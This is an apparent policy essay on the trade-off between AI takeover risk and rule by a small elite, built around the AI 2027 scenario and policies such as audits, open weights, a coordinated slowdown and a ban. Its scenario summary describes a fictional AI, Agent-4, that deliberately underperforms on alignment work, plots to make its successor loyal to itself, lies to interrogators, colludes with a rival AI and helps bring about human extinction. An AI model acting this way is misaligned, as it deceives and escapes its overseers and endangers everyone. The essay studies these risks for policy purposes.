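Governments face a problem much like the one Anthropic faced in writing Claude's constitution. If they leave the most powerful AI in the hands of a few careful people, an AI takeover may become less likely, but nobody else could check those people. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known illustration. In one of its two endings AI kills almost everyone, and in the other a small committee commands an obedient superintelligence.

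### Where the endings of "AI 2027" divide

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. But Agent-4 is misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and often couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. It secretly plans to make its successor serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

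Agent-3, an older model that helps to monitor Agent-4, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment work when random noise is added to them, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing the work badly. OpenBrain's safety researchers learn of this and circulate a memo about the danger. After someone leaks the memo to the press, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The researchers ask the committee to stop the use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead.

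In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4, and the US military deploys Agent-5 widely out of fear of China. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The deal is really between the two AI systems, and in 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

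In the slowdown ending, two committee members change their minds and the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the Agent-4 copies from their shared memory, making it harder for them to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. The new system makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

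As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead. To protect the project, the president closes the AI projects of the next five American companies under the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total for AI rises from 20% to 50%. In return, their leaders get a role in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, so it would count as a group of fewer than 25 people.

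The committee uses its power fairly well and releases its AI to the public, which brings rapid growth and prosperity. But the AI Futures Project calls this a takeover by the committee. Its members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard for them to plot against each other but gives the public no protection. Before the 2028 election, they give both major parties equal access to AI campaign advice, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle.

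The vote determines whether AI takes over, but the merger has much more effect on how few people are in charge. A government that didn't fear being overtaken by a rival could slow down without such a merger. In the story, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. There are ways to check compliance, but neither side trusts these methods enough or wants to be seen giving in, so the two sides agree on nothing.

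The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and now expects events to come later. Early in 2026, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, according to Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*. In July he told 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, more than a year after Agent-4 appears in the story. He also said the length of the coding tasks AI can complete seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, as the scenario had predicted, but METR's test had become too easy to measure this well.

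A delay of a year or two doesn't change who would be in control at the end. Kokotajlo's view of alignment is a bigger problem for the slowdown ending. In that ending, OpenBrain builds an aligned system about three months after the vote, but he now thinks three months is nowhere near enough and is unsure that even a decade would be.

### The trade-off in numbers

nonplus gives a 23% chance of rule by fewer than 25 people if researchers solve alignment. If AI takes over exactly when alignment fails, and the chance of takeover is *t*, then the chance of rule by a few is 0.23 × (1 − *t*) and the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.77 × (1 − *t*).

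| Chance of AI takeover | Chance that fewer than 25 people rule | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5% | 38.5% |
| 30% | 16.1% | 53.9% |
| 10% | 20.7% | 69.3% |

The top row matches Christiano's 50% estimate for the fastest possible development. Moving to the bottom row makes rule by a few almost twice as likely, because people can fight over control of AI only if AI hasn't already taken control. But the chance of avoiding both outcomes rises by much more. For every 100 AI takeovers that better alignment prevents, a few people end up ruling in 23 cases, and neither outcome occurs in the other 77.

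On these numbers, reducing the risk of takeover is always worthwhile if the 23% stays the same, but a policy like OpenBrain's merger would probably increase that figure. If the merger cut the chance of takeover from 50% to 10%, it would improve the overall odds unless it also raised the 23% to more than about 57%. If it cut the chance of takeover only to 40%, the limit would be about 36%. Concentrating power is therefore much easier to defend when it makes AI much safer than when it makes AI only slightly safer.

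The calculation assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the two outcomes are equally bad, although someone might prefer a tolerable dictator to extinction. It leaves out the case where a plotter seizes power and then loses it to his own AI. It also leaves out gradual disempowerment and rule by an elite of several hundred, so "avoiding both" doesn't mean that the public keeps control.

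### One project under government control

The merger in "AI 2027" is fictional, but some people have seriously proposed a single AI project. The scenario cites a Forethought study of Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global satellite network, as a possible model for governing advanced AI. It also cites earlier calls for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

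A single project would end the race between companies in the same country and could bring the best safety researchers together. It would also be easier to guard against theft than five separate companies. But a single project would not necessarily move slowly. OpenBrain's merger gives it far more computing power, and it builds superintelligence only six months after the committee votes to slow down.

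The danger of rule by a few would rise, especially with a national project. nonplus expects a government to stop a company leader who tries to take power, but a merger would put the government and that leader on the same side.

Supporters could answer that a project can have internal checks. OpenBrain's full committee has to approve any change to the AI's instructions, and those instructions tell the AI not to help with unapproved attempts to change its successors' goals. These rules would make it harder for one executive or president to take over alone, but they would not stop the committee if all its members agreed to keep power.

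An international project would give several rival governments a share of control, which would make such an agreement harder to reach. But governments that trusted one another enough to build superintelligence together might also be able to agree on a slowdown that doesn't put all the AI in one place.

### Outside audits

Audits leave AI companies separate and can check for both dangers at once. "AI 2027" mentions in passing that a method that reveals an AI's misaligned thoughts can also reveal a secret loyalty to a chief executive. A good audit could therefore reduce the risk of takeover without giving more power to anyone except perhaps the auditors.

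In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI. Companies would take in outside evaluators, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who worked inside a company permanently would learn far more than METR's researchers could in six days at OpenAI. But a company that admits them voluntarily can also limit what they see or ask them to leave.

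The White House Accord of 29 September, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. Dean Ball took the title of his essay on concentrated power from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" could restrain people who wanted more power. The accord is such a barrier, because a company that broke it would face embarrassment at most.

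The federal government also reviews models itself. An executive order of 2 June asks companies for a month of access before they release an advanced model, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The details are in a voluntary framework that was still secret in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the most advanced AI.

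A confidential review might catch a dangerous model, but it would also give the executive branch early access to the strongest AI while Congress, the courts and the public knew little about it. Since most of the risk nonplus describes involves a head of government, such a review could reduce the chance of AI takeover and raise the chance of rule by a few. Publishing the main findings, without details that would help hackers, would remove much of the problem.

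States can make audits compulsory, and Illinois has an audit law. But AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists a March proposal that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal had no legal force as of July. If Congress adopted it without a national audit rule, audits could depend entirely on companies' voluntary promises.

Auditors may find nothing, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually missed a secret loyalty even in small models. This is a good reason to give auditors the deeper access that Forethought recommends, rather than to give up on audits. A harder problem is that an audit protects the public only if somebody outside the company can act on its findings. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the July attack and let the tests continue. In an opinion column about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic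 researcher who accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", Sharma and Monalisa ask who can require a pause.

### Open-weight models

Releasing open-weight models has nearly the opposite effect of creating a single project. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, treats open-weight models as a counterweight to concentrated power, but one that needs defences against misuse.

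A government or company can't easily rule through exclusive access to AI if everyone else can run something nearly as good. Journalists, courts and opposition parties could get advice from a system whose owner can't secretly change it. Independent researchers could also study the system's internals, which would help alignment research.

But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. If a dangerous open-weight model were running on thousands of machines around the world, no single organisation could stop it. Users can also train away an open-weight model's safeguards. Kokotajlo thinks society could manage most misuse by small groups, but he makes an exception for biological weapons because defence against them may be harder than attack.

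Supporters of open release can reply that it also helps security. Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused. This is strong evidence that defenders should have good open-weight models, but it doesn't follow that companies should release every future model. A system that can find flaws in a company's servers is useful to both attackers and defenders, but one that can design a new virus may help attackers much more.

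Open release could raise the chance of AI takeover and still reduce the overall danger. If the chance of takeover is 10% and open release halves the 23% to 11.5%, the overall odds would improve as long as the chance of takeover stayed below about 22%. However, open release may not halve the 23%. It doesn't stop a president from equipping an army with loyal robots, and even a lag of about three months behind the leading company could be too long if that company had automated its research. Open release is therefore most useful for models well below the most dangerous level, where it can limit a company's hold over its customers without giving everyone the means to cause a disaster.

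### A coordinated slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which is meant to avoid both endings of the project's earlier story. *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to an arms control deal: each country can take time over safety because the other has to do the same.

Under Plan A, the countries forbid AI companies to let automated research set off a sudden burst of progress. They also make the companies publish how they train their models, including the values they try to instil, but customers' conversations stay private. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", the trained parameters that an open-weight release would publish. Companies in several countries can then catch up with the leader. If the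 deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal began.

A serious objection to any pause is that chips would keep accumulating during it. If one country broke the agreement after five years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power and go even faster. To address this, Plan A would give the United States and China switches that can disable each other's new data centres. It also suggests putting new centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

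Inspection seems feasible on Kokotajlo's account. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the equipment to monitor them would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too slow to catch up. These claims depend on advanced AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. If someone discovered how to train it with far fewer chips, inspectors watching the big data centres could miss the training.

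Plan A could reduce both dangers more directly than any other policy discussed here. More time would help researchers solve alignment, and wider access to AI would make it harder for one company or government to outmatch everyone else. Publishing a model's intended values would also make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in the model. For illustration, if the plan cut the chance of AI takeover from 50% to 10% and the chance of control by a small elite from 23% to 10%, the chance of avoiding both would be 81%.

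Plan A would still leave some dangerous years. In the mid-2030s it pauses AI development at a level where AI outperforms the best human experts, which is roughly what Forethought thinks an AI-enabled coup requires. An army could therefore replace its soldiers with AI during the pause, so Plan A also needs Forethought's rules for military AI.

It also does little to stop gradual disempowerment. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. People are rich, but they depend on the state much as the households in the earlier budget example do.

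Other supporters want to start sooner. Christiano would probably slow development now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions to stop it later if necessary (Christiano and Wiblin). In his essay, Amodei also calls for a slower pace, because he thinks AI's growing role in building its successors has drastically sped up progress since the summer.

Critics doubt that the leading AI companies were sincere when they agreed in September to "pace the frontier". In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that the heads of these companies also signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and have sped up since. Even after the September agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with better scores than before. rahulxyz concludes that people should ignore what the companies say about risk.

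That criticism goes too far, because OpenAI did pause training and shelve a model in September, which is hard to explain if its concern was only for show. But the criticism is a good reason not to rely on each company's own restraint. Sharma and Monalisa describe how every company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible, because each expects its rivals to continue. Rules that bind all of them would solve this problem, which individual promises can't do.

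Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, reject the belief that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Plan A doesn't depend on that belief, since a much smaller risk could justify a delay. But a delay might lead to deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented. Kokotajlo answers that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits, and the economy under Plan A would still roughly double every year.

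The strongest objection is that the deal probably won't happen. The AI Futures Project gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance, and Kokotajlo thinks that even with the deal, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. He now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese companies build largely on American progress, slowing the Americans would slow them too. The United States could start without a treaty, but this would work only as long as China remained behind or chose to cooperate.

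### A ban on superintelligence

A ban would go further than Plan A, which eventually allows superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. It would also create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI.

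In late November Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari argued that Congress couldn't wait until 2027. But a bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January expires with the old Congress, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

An effective ban on superintelligence would remove most of the danger that Christiano describes. It would also prevent a small group from relying on superintelligence to take power, which covers most of the routes to such rule in nonplus's estimate. But the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who doesn't believe superintelligence is coming, sees the people who control the software as the real risk. Even if she is wrong about superintelligence, a ban on it alone would leave governments free to use weaker AI for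 surveillance and policing. The bill's wider pause would help with future systems, but only until the new rules were in place.

Enforcing a ban could also concentrate power. A president who wanted to favour friendly companies could do so through an agency that decides which AI research is legal. If the ban bound companies but exempted the armed forces, the military could end up with the only advanced project. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the ban to the government too and let independent inspectors check compliance.

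Opponents usually say China would build superintelligence first if America stopped. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, answers that the danger threatens China too and that its government is also concerned. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, wants American companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the government negotiates with China. An American ban could give the two countries time to reach a deal, especially if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends on American progress. The case for a permanent ban in only one country is much less convincing.

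A ban would also give up the medical and scientific advances that superintelligence might bring. But people would keep today's AI, which Kokotajlo thinks could transform society on the scale of the internet over 20 years even if it never improved. Unlike a takeover, a ban could be reversed, since a later Congress could lift it if researchers found a way to build superintelligence safely.

The table shows the likely direction of each policy's effects, not their size. None of these policies would prevent gradual disempowerment by itself.

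| Policy | AI takeover | Rule by a few people | Appears to reduce both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Lower if it uses its lead to go slowly | Higher | No |
| One international project | Lower if the main powers join | Unclear: more governments share control, but of a single project | Unclear |
| Compulsory outside audits with published findings | Lower if someone can act on the findings | Lower | Yes |
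| Confidential government review | Somewhat lower | Possibly higher | No |
| Open-weight release of the strongest models | Higher | Lower, but not for government control of armies | No |
| Verified slowdown with open research and several developers | Lower | Lower if rules also cover military AI | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | Lower while it holds | Lower if it also binds the government | Yes |
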